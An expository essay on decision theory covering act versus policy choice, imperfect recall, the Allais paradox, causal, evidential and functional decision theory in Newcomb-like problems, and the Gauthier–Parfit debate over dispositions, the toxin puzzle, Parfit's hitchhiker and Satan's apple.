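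Here the probability of an observation depends on the policy, so P(x) becomes P(x | π). A policy of choosing the act that is best after an observation can therefore make that observation less likely. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes has the same structure.

The best act can differ from the one the best policy prescribes when the chance of an observation depends on what the chooser would do after seeing it. Merely influencing what one will observe does not cause this difference. For example, studying affects a student's chance of seeing a good exam result, but she has finished studying by the time she sees it.

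The best act and the best policy can also differ when the observations have fixed probabilities. Suppose the roads are icy on one day in ten, and that driving fast on ice saves Maria time worth $20, after allowing for the risk of a crash. On each dry day, her insurer, which is a good judge of drivers, charges her $5 more if it thinks she would drive fast on ice. Compared with driving slowly, the policy of driving fast on ice is worth 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 5 = −$2.50 a day. On an icy morning, though, driving fast is better by $20. What she pays on a dry day depends on what she would do on an icy one, so the policy's value is no longer a sum of terms that she can maximize separately. Counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in a later section, relies on this feature.

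### When memory fails

Maria leaves her keys in one of two lockers in the morning and has forgotten which by the evening, when she has time to open only one. Finding the keys is worth 10 if they are in the near locker and 6 if they are in the far locker, and not finding them is worth 0. Suppose she habitually leaves them in the far locker and looks there. Looking there in the evening is best because she expects the keys to be there, and leaving them there in the morning is best because she will look there. Each act is best given the other, yet this policy is worth 6, while using the near locker both times would be worth 10. If she could remember where she had put the keys, she would look there, so in the morning she would choose the near locker.

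In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) say that a chooser has perfect recall if, whenever she cannot tell two situations apart, the same sequence of observations and acts led to both. With perfect recall, it does not matter whether she settles everything at the start or decides as she goes along. Without it, a plan she would never want to abandon may not be the best plan, as with the lockers. She may also want to abandon the best plan halfway through, as their absent-minded driver does. Battigalli (1997) points out that she changes her mind even though her preferences over outcomes stay the same.

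A note in Maria's pocket would solve her problem, but Piccione and Rubinstein rule out such aids. The problem can also arise without forgetfulness. They mention an older interpretation by the mathematician J. R. Isbell, in which the chooser is an organization whose members share the same goals but cannot tell one another what they have done.

### When preferences change

Economists usually trace the study of changing preferences to a 1956 paper by Robert Strotz, and they often illustrate the problem with Ulysses. Before he hears the Sirens, he would most like to sail past them untied and continue home. His second choice is to get home tied to the mast, and his last is to stay on the Sirens' island. But once he hears the singing, he will want to stay, so he will not carry out the policy he originally liked best.

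The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* contrasts two ways Ulysses could plan his voyage past the Sirens. As a naive chooser, he assumes that he will carry out any plan he makes, so he sails untied and never gets home. As a sophisticated chooser, he predicts his later choices and treats them as facts about the world, so he has himself tied to the mast, the best he can do given what he will want later.

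Preferences can also change in this sense just because time passes. For example, an agent might always care only about today and tomorrow. On Monday, it would rather receive 5 on Tuesday than 10 on Wednesday, because it doesn't yet care about Wednesday. On Tuesday, it prefers the 10. Everitt and colleagues avoid such reversals in their model of repeated choice by giving the agent a fixed lifetime, so that it always counts future payoffs up to the same end point.

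### When preferences break expected utility

Preferences can also stay the same but fail to fit expected utility. The standard case is the Allais paradox, in which people face two separate problems, each a choice between a risky and a safe option in a lottery with 100 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A, risky | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Problem A, safe | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
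| Problem B, risky | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Problem B, safe | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

People tend to prefer the safe option in problem A and the risky one in problem B. No assignment of utilities to the prizes can produce this pattern. Within each problem, tickets 35–100 pay the same amount under both options, so they cancel out, and the remaining tickets offer the same choice in A and B.

Now suppose the chooser learns whether her ticket is 34 or lower before she decides. If it is, then in both problems she can choose between $2,400 for certain and a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500. She had planned to play safe in A and take the risk in B. If she considers only what can still happen, she will make the same choice in both, so she will depart from her plan in at least one.

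The economist Peter Hammond used this kind of conflict to argue for expected utility. He held that behavior at each point should depend only on the consequences still available there. Only someone who maximizes expected utility and updates by conditioning can always follow this principle and also carry out the plan that looked best at the start. The argument also needs a continuity condition, which rules out caring about one kind of outcome infinitely more than another. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, notes that consistency even holds by construction if one treats each choice as the start of a new problem and ignores earlier intentions.

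Defenders of the Allais preferences answer that the past can matter. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, holds that a risk someone has run can still affect her preferences after it has passed. The chooser in problem A has missed a good chance of $2,400, while the chooser in problem B has escaped a good chance of getting nothing, so they may reasonably choose differently. Edward McClennen defended "resolute" choice, which means sticking to the plan that was best at the outset.

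The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is hard to see what it would mean to act against one's all-things-considered preferences for the sake of a plan. If Maria values keeping to her plans, her ranking of the outcomes should already reflect that. The encyclopedia suggests that resolute choosers may be thinking of a different problem, in which the later points offer no free choice. If so, this part of the dispute is partly about levels, because the two sides disagree about whether the later act is still up for choice.

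### Whole strategies and single moves

Game theorists draw a sequence of choices as a tree, with a branch for each possible move. A strategy is a policy for the whole tree, and it includes a move for every situation, even those that the strategy itself prevents. One can compare whole strategies and pick the best, or work backward from the end of the tree, finding the best move at each point assuming that all later moves will be the best ones too.

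Suppose Maria has to pay 0.5 for the weather forecast. She chooses whether to buy it, whether to take the umbrella if she does not buy it, and whether to take the umbrella after each of the two possible forecasts if she does. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 strategies, but she can work backward instead of comparing them all. With the forecast she can expect 8.6, or 8.1 after subtracting its price. Without it she would take the umbrella and get 8. She should therefore buy the forecast, and comparing all 16 strategies gives the same answer.

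Decision theorists call a chooser dynamically consistent when her later acts match her plan. The proof above shows that she is dynamically consistent when there is a single observation. Repeating the proof from the last choice back to the first extends the result to longer decision trees, provided that nothing responds to moves she has not yet made.

This guarantee can fail in Newcomb-like problems. The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a case called Newcomb Insurance, which Wolfgang Schwarz analyzes in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if a very reliable predictor forecast one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing what is in the opaque box, the chooser must bet on whether the forecast was right. She wins $25 or loses $75 if she bets that it was right, and wins $75 or loses $25 if she bets that it was wrong.

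| Plan | Forecast was one-boxing | Forecast was two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

A causal chooser comparing whole plans would never bet "right". Under either forecast, taking one box and betting "right" leaves her $50 worse off than taking both boxes and betting "wrong", and taking both boxes and betting "right" leaves her $50 worse off than taking one box and betting "wrong". But after she has chosen her boxes, she bets "right" because she knows what she took and trusts the predictor, even though nothing except her own first move has happened in between.

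The conflict arises because a causal chooser treats her past acts as evidence about the forecast, but not the acts she is still considering. When she compares plans, she gives each forecast the same probability in every row of the table. But after she has taken one box, she is confident that the predictor foresaw it. An evidential chooser has no such conflict. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, the four plans are worth $123, $75, $25 and −$23 to her, in the order of the table. She picks the first and carries it out.

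Ahmed concludes that causal theorists cannot consistently rely on the dominance argument for two-boxing. He argues that if a chooser should never perform an act that she knows to be worse than some particular alternative, the same should hold for a sequence of acts. Schwarz replies that she controls only one act at a time. The better plan always differs from hers in both acts, and she cannot change both at either stage. He thinks she should treat her future choice like somebody else's. She is like a prisoner who would gain if he and his partner both stayed silent but cannot bring that about alone.

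This is a coherent defense of judging acts, but it has an unwelcome consequence, which Schwarz accepts. If a causal chooser faced both decisions at once, she would be choosing a plan, and she should then not settle on the combination she would carry out one step at a time. So what she ought to do depends on whether she makes the choices together or a minute apart, even if she learns nothing in that minute.

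### Three theories for repeated choice

The theories that Everitt and colleagues built for repeated choice make these differences exact. After a history h of acts and observations, the agent considers an act a, expecting to follow policy π from then on. It will next observe some e, which has utility u(e). All three theories use the same form:

value of a after h = Σₑ p(e) · [u(e) + value of continuing with π after e].

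They differ only in the probability p(e). Writing μ for the agent's model of the world, these are:

- causal: μ(e | h, do(a))
- action-evidential: μ(e | h, a)
- policy-evidential: μ(e | h, a, and the agent follows π afterward).

Each theory also requires that, after every history, the policy prescribes the act with the highest value at that point, so the agent will carry out its plan. The policy-evidential agent uses its future policy as evidence but must still be willing to perform each act when the time comes, so it does not simply pick the policy that looks best at the start.

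This requirement excludes a valuable policy in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. If the predictor is 99 percent accurate, looking and then taking one box regardless of what is inside has a policy-evidential value of $990,000. But an agent that saw the million would take both boxes, as evidential choosers do when the boxes are transparent, so it would not carry out the policy. Both evidential agents therefore refuse to look, though looking is free. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under the ordinary premises, free information never makes a chooser worse off on average, as with Maria's weather forecast. The evidential agents avoid information here because what they expect to see depends on what they would do after seeing it.

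All three theories can be compared on the longer kitten problem, where an agent can pay a doctor to remove a parasite before the agent might meet a kitten. Half of all agents are infected. The doctor costs 4, being ill is worth −10 and petting a kitten is worth 1. Among agents that skip the doctor, healthy ones always meet a kitten and infected ones meet one with probability 0.2. Infected agents that meet a kitten pet it with probability 0.8, and healthy agents do so with probability 0.2. These figures give the following results.

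| Theory | Would pet a kitten | Value of skipping the doctor | Value of the doctor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Yes | −4.4 | −4 | Doctor |
| Action-evidential | No | −30/7, about −4.3 | −4 | Doctor |
| Policy-evidential | No | −110/31, about −3.5 | −4 | No doctor |

The action-evidential agent thinks that if it skips the doctor, it has a 2/5 chance of falling ill without meeting a kitten. The policy-evidential agent also considers that it would not pet one, and lowers that chance to 10/31.

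The lower figure depends on an oddity of the model. Every history contains two acts, so an agent that never meets a kitten still makes a second choice that has no effect, and the model gives each option a probability of 1/2. Without this idle choice, the same formula gives skipping the doctor a value of −210/41, about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent goes to the doctor too. The formula conditions on the agent's history being compatible with its policy. A history without a kitten is compatible with any policy about kittens, so conditioning makes such histories more likely. In this problem, only infected agents have them.

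The policy-evidential agent ought to learn from having a rule against petting kittens, whether or not it ever meets one. Suppose that four-fifths of infected agents and one-fifth of healthy agents have a rule of petting kittens. An agent with the opposite rule then has only a 1/5 chance of being infected, and skipping the doctor is worth −2. This reasoning supports the intended result, but it needs a model in which the rule is a separate variable from the acts.

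### Giving the rule its own node

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives such a model. A causal graph represents variables as nodes and direct influences as arrows. An intervention on a variable sets its value and cuts the arrows leading into it. A mechanized graph adds a second node for each variable, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its influences. A decision's mechanism is the rule the chooser follows.

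Newcomb's problem then has two routes from the rule to the payoff:

decision rule → decision → payoff

decision rule → prediction mechanism → prediction → payoff

No arrow connects the decision with the prediction. They usually match because the rule influences both.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) conditions on the decision node. The chooser's taking one box is evidence about her rule, and so about the prediction and the money. Causal decision theory (CDT) sets the decision node instead, which removes the arrow from the rule to the decision. The decision then carries no information about the rule, so the prediction's probability doesn't change and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. Functional decision theory (FDT) sets the node for the rule, which affects both the decision and the prediction, so taking one box is better.

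In these graphs, if the rule can affect the payoff only through the decision, does not affect what the chooser observes, and shares no hidden cause with the payoff, then it makes no difference whether she chooses the rule or the decision. The lender and the insurer each add another route from Maria's rule to her payoff.

The choice of node does not fully distinguish the theories, as a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy shows. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose Maria sets the rule in her own head. On an ordinary physical notion of cause, this does not affect the rule in her copy's head, so she should defect. FDT treats the two rules as one mathematical object, so setting one sets the other, and she should cooperate. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe FDT as a version of CDT that chooses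 a rule instead of an act and uses a logical notion of cause. Combining these options gives six theories.

| Theory | What it does | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, million visible | Copy in a prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the decision | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Sets the decision | Both | Both | Defect |
| FDT for single decisions | Sets the decision, with logical causes | One box | Both | Cooperate |
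| EDT for rules | Conditions on the rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| CDT for rules | Sets the rule | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Sets the rule, with logical causes | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Theories in which the agent chooses a rule also leave her observations out of the expected utility calculation. MacDermott and colleagues argue that this is essential. An agent who chose a rule after taking into account that the million is in front of her would still take both boxes.

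The theories also require different evidence. A researcher could find the probabilities that CDT uses by randomly assigning acts to people who face the same problem. For CDT applied to rules, she would randomly assign the rules. Greene's two experiments on Newcomb's problem are close to these, since one varied the act and the other varied the decision theory. EDT requires only records of what people did and how they fared. Applying FDT requires knowing what would happen if a piece of mathematics had a different output, and no one has worked out how to learn that from an experiment. MacDermott and colleagues think EDT applied to rules is probably an adequate substitute, since it seems to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined.

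## If a disposition is worth having, is it rational to act on it?

A disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way, and other people can sometimes detect it. When the lender studied Maria before offering her a loan, being disposed to repay was worth $60 more to her than being disposed to keep the money, but once she had the money, keeping it was worth $200 more than repaying. One response is that repaying would be a bad act from a good disposition. The philosopher David Gauthier, who wanted to show that self-interested people have reason to be moral, held instead that if a disposition is the best one to have, acting on it is rational.

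### Gauthier's argument

On the standard theory of self-interest, an act is rational if the agent can expect it to be best for her. Darwall (2022) describes Gauthier's complaint that this theory is in a way self-defeating, because people who follow it are likely to do worse, by its own measure, than people who follow a different theory.

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier illustrates this with a story adapted from David Hume. A farmer needs help with his harvest next week, and his neighbor will need help a week later. The farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he will lose nothing if he accepts help and gives none in return. The neighbor can see this and doesn't help. Both harvest alone, which is worse for each than helping each other.

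The farmer would do best if he merely seemed trustworthy. Gauthier replied that people are too "translucent" for this, meaning that they can't reliably hide their intentions from those they deal with. Someone who intends to break promises whenever it benefits him will therefore miss out on many good agreements, and will do better to be someone who keeps promises. McClennen (1988) points out in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* that the trustworthy person gains from the opportunities she gets, not from the choices she makes once she has them.

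A defender of the standard theory can agree so far. Gauthier goes further. He judges only dispositions by their expected benefit, and he calls an act rational if it comes from the best disposition. Keeping a promise can then be rational even for someone who knows that breaking it would be better for her.

### The hitchhiker and the toxin

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a case with higher stakes. Maria is stranded in the desert without money, and a driver offers to take her to town if she will pay him when they arrive. In the version that readers discuss in the comments on Chappell's blog post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, the price is $100 and the alternative is death. The driver is a good judge of whether she would pay.

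Suppose survival is worth $1,000,000 to Maria, and the driver judges her correctly with probability R. Being disposed to pay is worth R × $999,900 to her, and being disposed not to pay is worth (1 − R) × $1,000,000. If R is 0.99, these come to $989,901 and $10,000. The disposition to pay is better whenever R is above about 0.500025. But by the time she reaches town she has already been saved, so she is $100 better off if she doesn't pay. The problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

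Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) separates the disposition from the act even more sharply. A billionaire will pay you $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and you may change your mind once you have the money. If a day's illness is as bad as losing $10,000, the payoffs are as follows.

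| | You intend to drink at midnight | You do not intend to drink |
|---|---|---|
| You drink | $990,000 | −$10,000 |
| You do not drink | $1,000,000 | $0 |

If you plan at midnight to drop the intention in the morning, you do not intend to drink. The contract rules out hypnosis and outside incentives, such as hiring someone to kill you if you don't drink.

Kavka thinks that an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act. In his toxin puzzle, the offer of a million dollars for intending to drink a toxin gives you a reason to intend to drink it but no reason to drink it, so you can't form the intention, or can do so only with great difficulty. He argues that you can't intend to do something merely because the intention would be useful, just as you can't believe something merely because someone offers to pay you to believe it.

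Gauthier thinks you should drink the toxin. He imagines you spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube set to release the toxin into your mouth at the appointed hour. If the billionaire counted this as intending to drink, the million would be worth an unpleasant night and a day's illness. Deciding to drink would get you the money without the unpleasant night, so Gauthier thinks it must be rational too. He grants that some people will think drinking is mad, but he thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

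### The coconut and the robber

Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, agrees that it can be rational to acquire such dispositions but denies that this makes it rational to act on them. His counterexamples push Gauthier through three versions of his principle. The first is:

If we acquired a disposition because we reasonably believed that doing so would make our lives go better, it is rational to act on it.

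Suppose Maria shares a desert island with a man who always carries out his threats. Each can tell what the other is disposed to do. He has a bomb and plans to make her his slave by threatening to set it off. Her only way to stay free is to become someone who ignores threats, and she does. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. Her disposition was a good bet when she acquired it, so (A) implies that she should refuse and die.

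Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion, but later moved to a second version:

(B) If we have reason to believe that we made our lives go better by acquiring a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

The disposition is about to kill Maria, so she no longer has reason to think that acquiring it made her life go better. Parfit therefore adds that she would have died some time ago without it. On balance it has still benefited her, so (B) implies that she should let the man blow her up. In case death seems better than slavery, he also adds that a rescue party has just landed, and that she will soon be free if she hands over the coconut. She would now be rational to get rid of the disposition if she could, and it is hard to see why acting on it should still be rational. This leads to the third version:

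It is rational to act on a disposition if we have reason to believe that having it is making our lives go better now.

Maria can now hand over the coconut. But (C) also undermines Gauthier's case for keeping promises. Being trustworthy benefits her while she negotiates an agreement, but may be only a burden once she has to keep it. If she could secretly break her promise, the best disposition to have then would be one that let her break it. The same is true of the hitchhiker once she is in town, and of someone who wakes up with the billionaire's million in her account.

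Mark Vorobej raised a similar objection to Gauthier's defense of nuclear deterrence. Being disposed to retaliate may be best before an attack, but after one it can only cause more deaths. In *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), MacIntosh considers several ways of rescuing Gauthier's defense and finds that none works. A rational agent will drop the disposition after the attack if she can, and if she can't, it makes her retaliate without giving her a reason to. In *Preference's Progress* (1991), he proposes that she change her preferences instead. If she comes to prefer cooperating with other cooperators, she can cooperate and still do what she most prefers. This preserves the standard link between preferences and acts, but she must be able to adopt a preference because it would be useful.

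Parfit's other example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. An armed robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threatening him becomes pointless. While the drug lasts, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them and beats his children because he loves them. Having the disposition is in his interest throughout, so even (C) implies that these acts are rational.

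Gauthier objected that the crazy acts do some good, since they convince the robber. Parfit removes this benefit by supposing that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does. The acts then have only bad effects. The man may even perform them because he believes they are irrational, yet Gauthier would have to call them rational.

### Kagan's objection

Gauthier originally argued for his view from within the standard theory. On that theory, if it would be better for us to believe Gauthier's theory, it is rational to change our beliefs accordingly. He concluded that his theory was the true one. Shelly Kagan replied, in a letter to Parfit, that this argument can't work. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, since the two are incompatible. If the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter which beliefs are rational according to it.

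The objection leaves open that Gauthier's theory is true for some other reason. He later dropped the standard theory as a premise and argued directly that we would do better if we accepted his. Parfit answers that a belief can be useful without being true. Gauthier himself imagined a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about rationality, and accepted that the beliefs would still be false. (Whether it counts against a theory that it recommends its own replacement is a question for a later section.)

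Gauthier also argued that if it is rational to adopt a policy of deterrence, one cannot consistently call the acts it requires irrational. David Lewis had accepted that it could be rational to intend to retaliate, but denied that it would be rational to retaliate. Parfit defended Lewis by distinguishing what is necessary for a policy to work from its side effects. In the toxin puzzle, for instance, you have to intend to drink the toxin to get the money, but you don't have to drink it.

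### A better defense of Gauthier

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier asks which way of deliberating makes a person's life go best, and no longer holds that it is rational to act on just any useful disposition. He judges a way of deliberating by the acts it leads to and also by the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. The farmer can't sincerely promise to help his neighbor if he knows he will have sufficient reason not to, so he must be able to regard his promise as a good enough reason to help when the time comes.

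Parfit could reply that the farmer should get himself to believe this although it is false. Gauthier thinks this reply relies on a bad analogy between action and belief. Beliefs aim at truth, so we can judge ways of forming beliefs by whether they lead to true ones. Parfit assumes that acts have a similar standard, being the best act available at the time, and that good deliberation aims to meet it. Gauthier sees no reason to accept such a standard for each separate act when the agent wants her life as a whole to go well. This argument avoids Kagan's objection because it doesn't assume that the standard theory is true.

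His new test is whether keeping a commitment leaves you better off than if you had made none. If you promise to meet someone tomorrow "come what may", and then remember that you need the time to prepare for an important interview, you would have done better to promise nothing, so you may break the promise. But if you offer $100 for something that is worth that much to you, you should pay even if you later realize that the seller would have taken $50. The test also implies that the hitchhiker should pay and that the toxin drinker should drink.

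The test also led Gauthier to withdraw part of his earlier defense of deterrence. Carrying out a failed threat normally leaves you worse off than if you had never made it. It may still be rational for a firm to retaliate when a competitor cuts prices, if the firm has gained more from its general policy of retaliating than this retaliation will cost. But no policy could make it rational to carry out an "apocalyptic" threat, because the harm would outweigh everything the policy had gained.

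Risk causes further trouble. In one of Gauthier's examples, exchanging help with a neighbor will be worth 8 to you with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, while working alone is worth 5. Promising to return the neighbor's help looks worthwhile, because it has an expected value of 6.4. But if you are unlucky, keeping the promise will leave you with 0 instead of 5, and the test no longer requires you to keep it. The neighbor gets 10 if you return the help, 0 if you don't, and 9 if she works alone. If you will keep your promise only when you are lucky, her expected value from helping you is only 8, so she won't help. A general policy of keeping such promises might solve the problem, because gains from other occasions could cover the loss. Otherwise, Gauthier's rational agent has to give up the exchange, even though it has a higher expected value than working alone.

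This version is an improvement, but it is close to Parfit's principle (B). If Maria's policy of ignoring threats once saved her life, she may be better off on the whole for having adopted it, even if she now dies because she ignores a threat over a coconut. The robber's victim is less of a problem, because his frenzy is hardly a way of deliberating. But one could imagine a drug that made him reason carefully toward whatever would frustrate his aims.

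### Plans and second thoughts

McClennen's theory of resolute choice supports Gauthier in a different way. He denies that sticking to a plan means acting against one's preferences. The resolute agent always does what she prefers at the time, because her preferences among acts depend on the plan she has adopted. She may prefer paying the driver as part of the plan that got her out of the desert, even though she would rather have the $100 if she considered that outcome alone. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains that the plan has to be defensible both when she makes it and when she carries it out. Planning saves effort and resources she values at both times.

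The philosopher Michael Bratman also thinks that plans have authority over later choices, but less of it. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he argues that people are better off with habits of not reopening every question, because they have limited time to think and need to coordinate what they do. So it can be rational to carry out a plan without reconsidering it. The toxin puzzle is different, because the drinker has plenty of time to think and nothing to coordinate.

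The toxin case also differs from ordinary temptation. Suppose Maria plans to have one glass of wine at dinner and knows that she will briefly want a second. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, asks why she can intend to resist the wine but can't intend to drink the toxin. She expects her preferences to change temporarily in the wine case but not in the toxin case. Bratman, in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (2009), answers by considering how she will feel about her choice afterward. She can expect to regret a second glass, so she has reason to stick to her plan. If she doesn't drink the toxin, she will be rich and healthy and have nothing to regret. Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, presents this as a middle course between always sticking to a plan and following whatever preferences one has at the moment.

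Bratman sides with Kavka about the toxin, and his reasoning seems to imply that the hitchhiker may keep her money too, unless she cares about more than the $100. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), he holds that a rational planner must suppose that each step will be rationally permissible when the time comes to carry it out. He also rejects McClennen's comparison of a plan to a bargain between a person's earlier and later selves, because the earlier self will no longer be there to respond if the later one breaks the deal.

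### Does the game reward the act or the disposition?

Whether Gauthier's followers do better depends on what they are rewarded for. Barnes (1997) distinguishes two kinds of game in *Constraint Games and the Orthodox Theory of Rationality*. In a behavior game, such as Newcomb's problem, the reward depends on a prediction of what the player will do. In a disposition game, such as the toxin puzzle, the reward depends on whether the player has a certain disposition. The billionaire could turn the toxin puzzle into a behavior game by paying people he predicted would drink.

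Barnes argues that followers of the standard theory do much better than Gauthier's followers in disposition games and only slightly worse in behavior games, because they can exploit their own weakness of will. Someone who thinks that drinking the toxin is irrational can still train herself to develop a tendency to drink it, then try to resist it once she has the money. Gauthier's follower thinks that drinking is rational, so she has no reason to resist it.

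Suppose this training gives her an intention strong enough to satisfy the scanner, but she then drinks only half the time. With the payoffs above, she earns $995,000 on average, while Gauthier's follower earns $990,000. If the billionaire instead predicted her behavior perfectly, she would be paid only when she was going to drink, and would average $495,000. She should then make the habit as strong as she can, and would do almost as well as Gauthier's follower.

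Much depends on whether a tendency the agent hopes to overcome counts as an intention. Kavka would say it doesn't if she already plans to change her mind at midnight. Barnes uses a looser notion, on which a person can be disposed to do something while predicting that she won't. He also denies that the ideal agent is perfectly rational, since a perfectly rational agent would lack the useful skill of controlling her own weakness. He seems right that this skill is useful, but it is less clear that the billionaire's scanner would register such a disposition as an intention.

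Barnes classes the hitchhiker case as a disposition game. If the driver is judging Maria's sincerity, she might sincerely mean to pay and then change her mind in town. But in the version popular on LessWrong, the driver predicts whether she will pay, which makes it a behavior game. Some commenters on Chappell's post defend updateless decision theory and its relatives by saying they are meant for a world that responds only to what people would do, not to how they think. This answers examples in which a demon punishes people for being rational, but not the coconut case, because the man with the bomb normally responds only to what Maria would do.

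### A standard and a procedure

Parfit holds that each level has its own correct answer. Under the standard theory, Maria should become trustworthy if she can, because becoming trustworthy is an act with good expected effects. The theory also implies that some of the acts that follow will be irrational. She can't avoid irrationality, since passing up the chance to become trustworthy would also be irrational. The best she can do is to acquire the disposition and accept that she will sometimes act irrationally as a result.

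Moral philosophers have had a similar argument about utilitarianism, the view that morality is about making things go as well as possible for everyone. Act utilitarians hold that an act is right if it has the best consequences. Rule utilitarians hold that an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. Gauthier's theory differs from the standard theory of self-interest in roughly the way that rule utilitarianism differs from act utilitarianism. J. J. C. Smart accused rule utilitarians of "rule-worship", because they would follow a useful rule even when they knew that breaking it would do more good. Parfit's complaint about dying over a coconut is much the same. Bratman tries to avoid Smart's charge by applying his two-level view only to cases where someone carries out a plan from habit, without deliberating again.

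Act utilitarians often reply that their theory is a standard of rightness, meaning an account of what makes an act right, and not a decision procedure, meaning a way of choosing. A doctor may save more patients by following a checklist than by calculating the consequences of each treatment, even though the consequences make a treatment right or wrong. Similarly, a follower of the standard theory could judge acts by their expected benefit but decide what to do by asking what she has promised.

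The checklist and the hitchhiker's disposition to pay are only partly alike, as Gauthier's discussion shows. The checklist is useful only because doctors make mistakes. The disposition is useful even if the hitchhiker never makes mistakes, because the driver responds to it. The checklist also usually leads to the act that is rational by the standard, but whenever the hitchhiker is rescued, her disposition leads her to pay, which is irrational by that standard.

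It is also hard to decide by one procedure while judging acts by a different standard. If Maria believes that paying would be irrational, she may be unable to intend to pay without something like hypnosis. Parfit allows that it might therefore be in her interest to acquire a false belief about rationality, but points out that this may also be hard. She could also bind herself in advance, which the next section discusses, but there are few ways to do that in the desert.

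Suppose Maria has reached town and is standing at a cash machine. Paying is now the worse act, although it was better for her to be disposed to pay. If only the act matters, she should keep the $100, and Parfit would add that she should overcome her disposition if she can. But if she had been ready to overcome it at the cash machine, a good enough driver would have noticed and left her in the desert. Saying that each level has its own correct answer doesn't tell her which answer to act on. Parfit thinks what is rational to do now depends on which act is best, while Gauthier thinks her reasons for making the promise are still reasons to keep it.

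## Should you follow the policy you would have chosen before you knew your situation?

If Maria could have signed an enforceable contract in the desert, nobody would call her irrational for signing it. The driver would have taken her to town, and she would have had to pay him. Binding, which means irrevocably committing oneself now to a later action, gets her the benefits of a good policy. It is less clear what she should do if she couldn't bind herself or never thought of it.

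### Satan's Apple

Binding can matter even when nobody predicts anything. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) devise a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. He speeds up as he goes, so he finishes in a finite time. Eve may eat whatever she takes, but God will expel her from the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces.

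In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) assigns the first piece a utility of 1/2 for Eve, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and expulsion a utility of −10. Eve believes that her choice about one piece neither affects her other choices nor gives her evidence about them. Taking the first piece is better by 1/2 whatever else she does, because one more piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she had stopped after ten pieces, she would have had 1023/1024. She has a good reason to take each piece even though she can foresee all of this.

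If Eve had to choose all her pieces at once, she could pick a large finite number. No number is best, since one more piece is always better, but any of them beats −9. Binding herself at the start would work just as well. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rational people in situations like Eve's are punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

Arntzenius and colleagues also deny that Eve's sequence of choices could be irrational if each choice in it is rational, because a person only ever faces particular choices at particular times. To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with an infinite line of advisers in separate cubicles, each advising on one piece. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37. An evidential decision theorist who thought the other advisers were like him might recommend against taking it,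 because his doing so would be evidence that they would do the same. Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists and reject this reasoning.

### An extra option or a strong will

Meacham points out that "binding" can mean having an extra option, such as a button that makes Satan stop after the millionth piece, or having willpower, the ability to make a plan and always carry it out.

The defense of Eve needs the extra option. Willpower does not help someone who follows standard decision theory, because the theory requires her to take the next piece even after she has taken a million. If she refused it as planned, she would no longer be following the theory. Her self-control would also have to be perfect. Arntzenius and colleagues note that if she had an independent one in ten million chance of lapsing at each later piece, she would take infinitely many of them with probability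 1.

This defense relies on what Meacham calls the Binding Principle, which says that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it occurs only for people who can't bind themselves. He rejects the principle because giving Eve a way to bind herself would give her a different problem with more options, and a theory's good advice there doesn't excuse its bad advice here. Omniscience would be useful too, but we still judge a theory by its advice to people who aren't omniscient. Meacham also argues that some theories don't lead to disaster without binding. If they all did, the excuse would be a good one.

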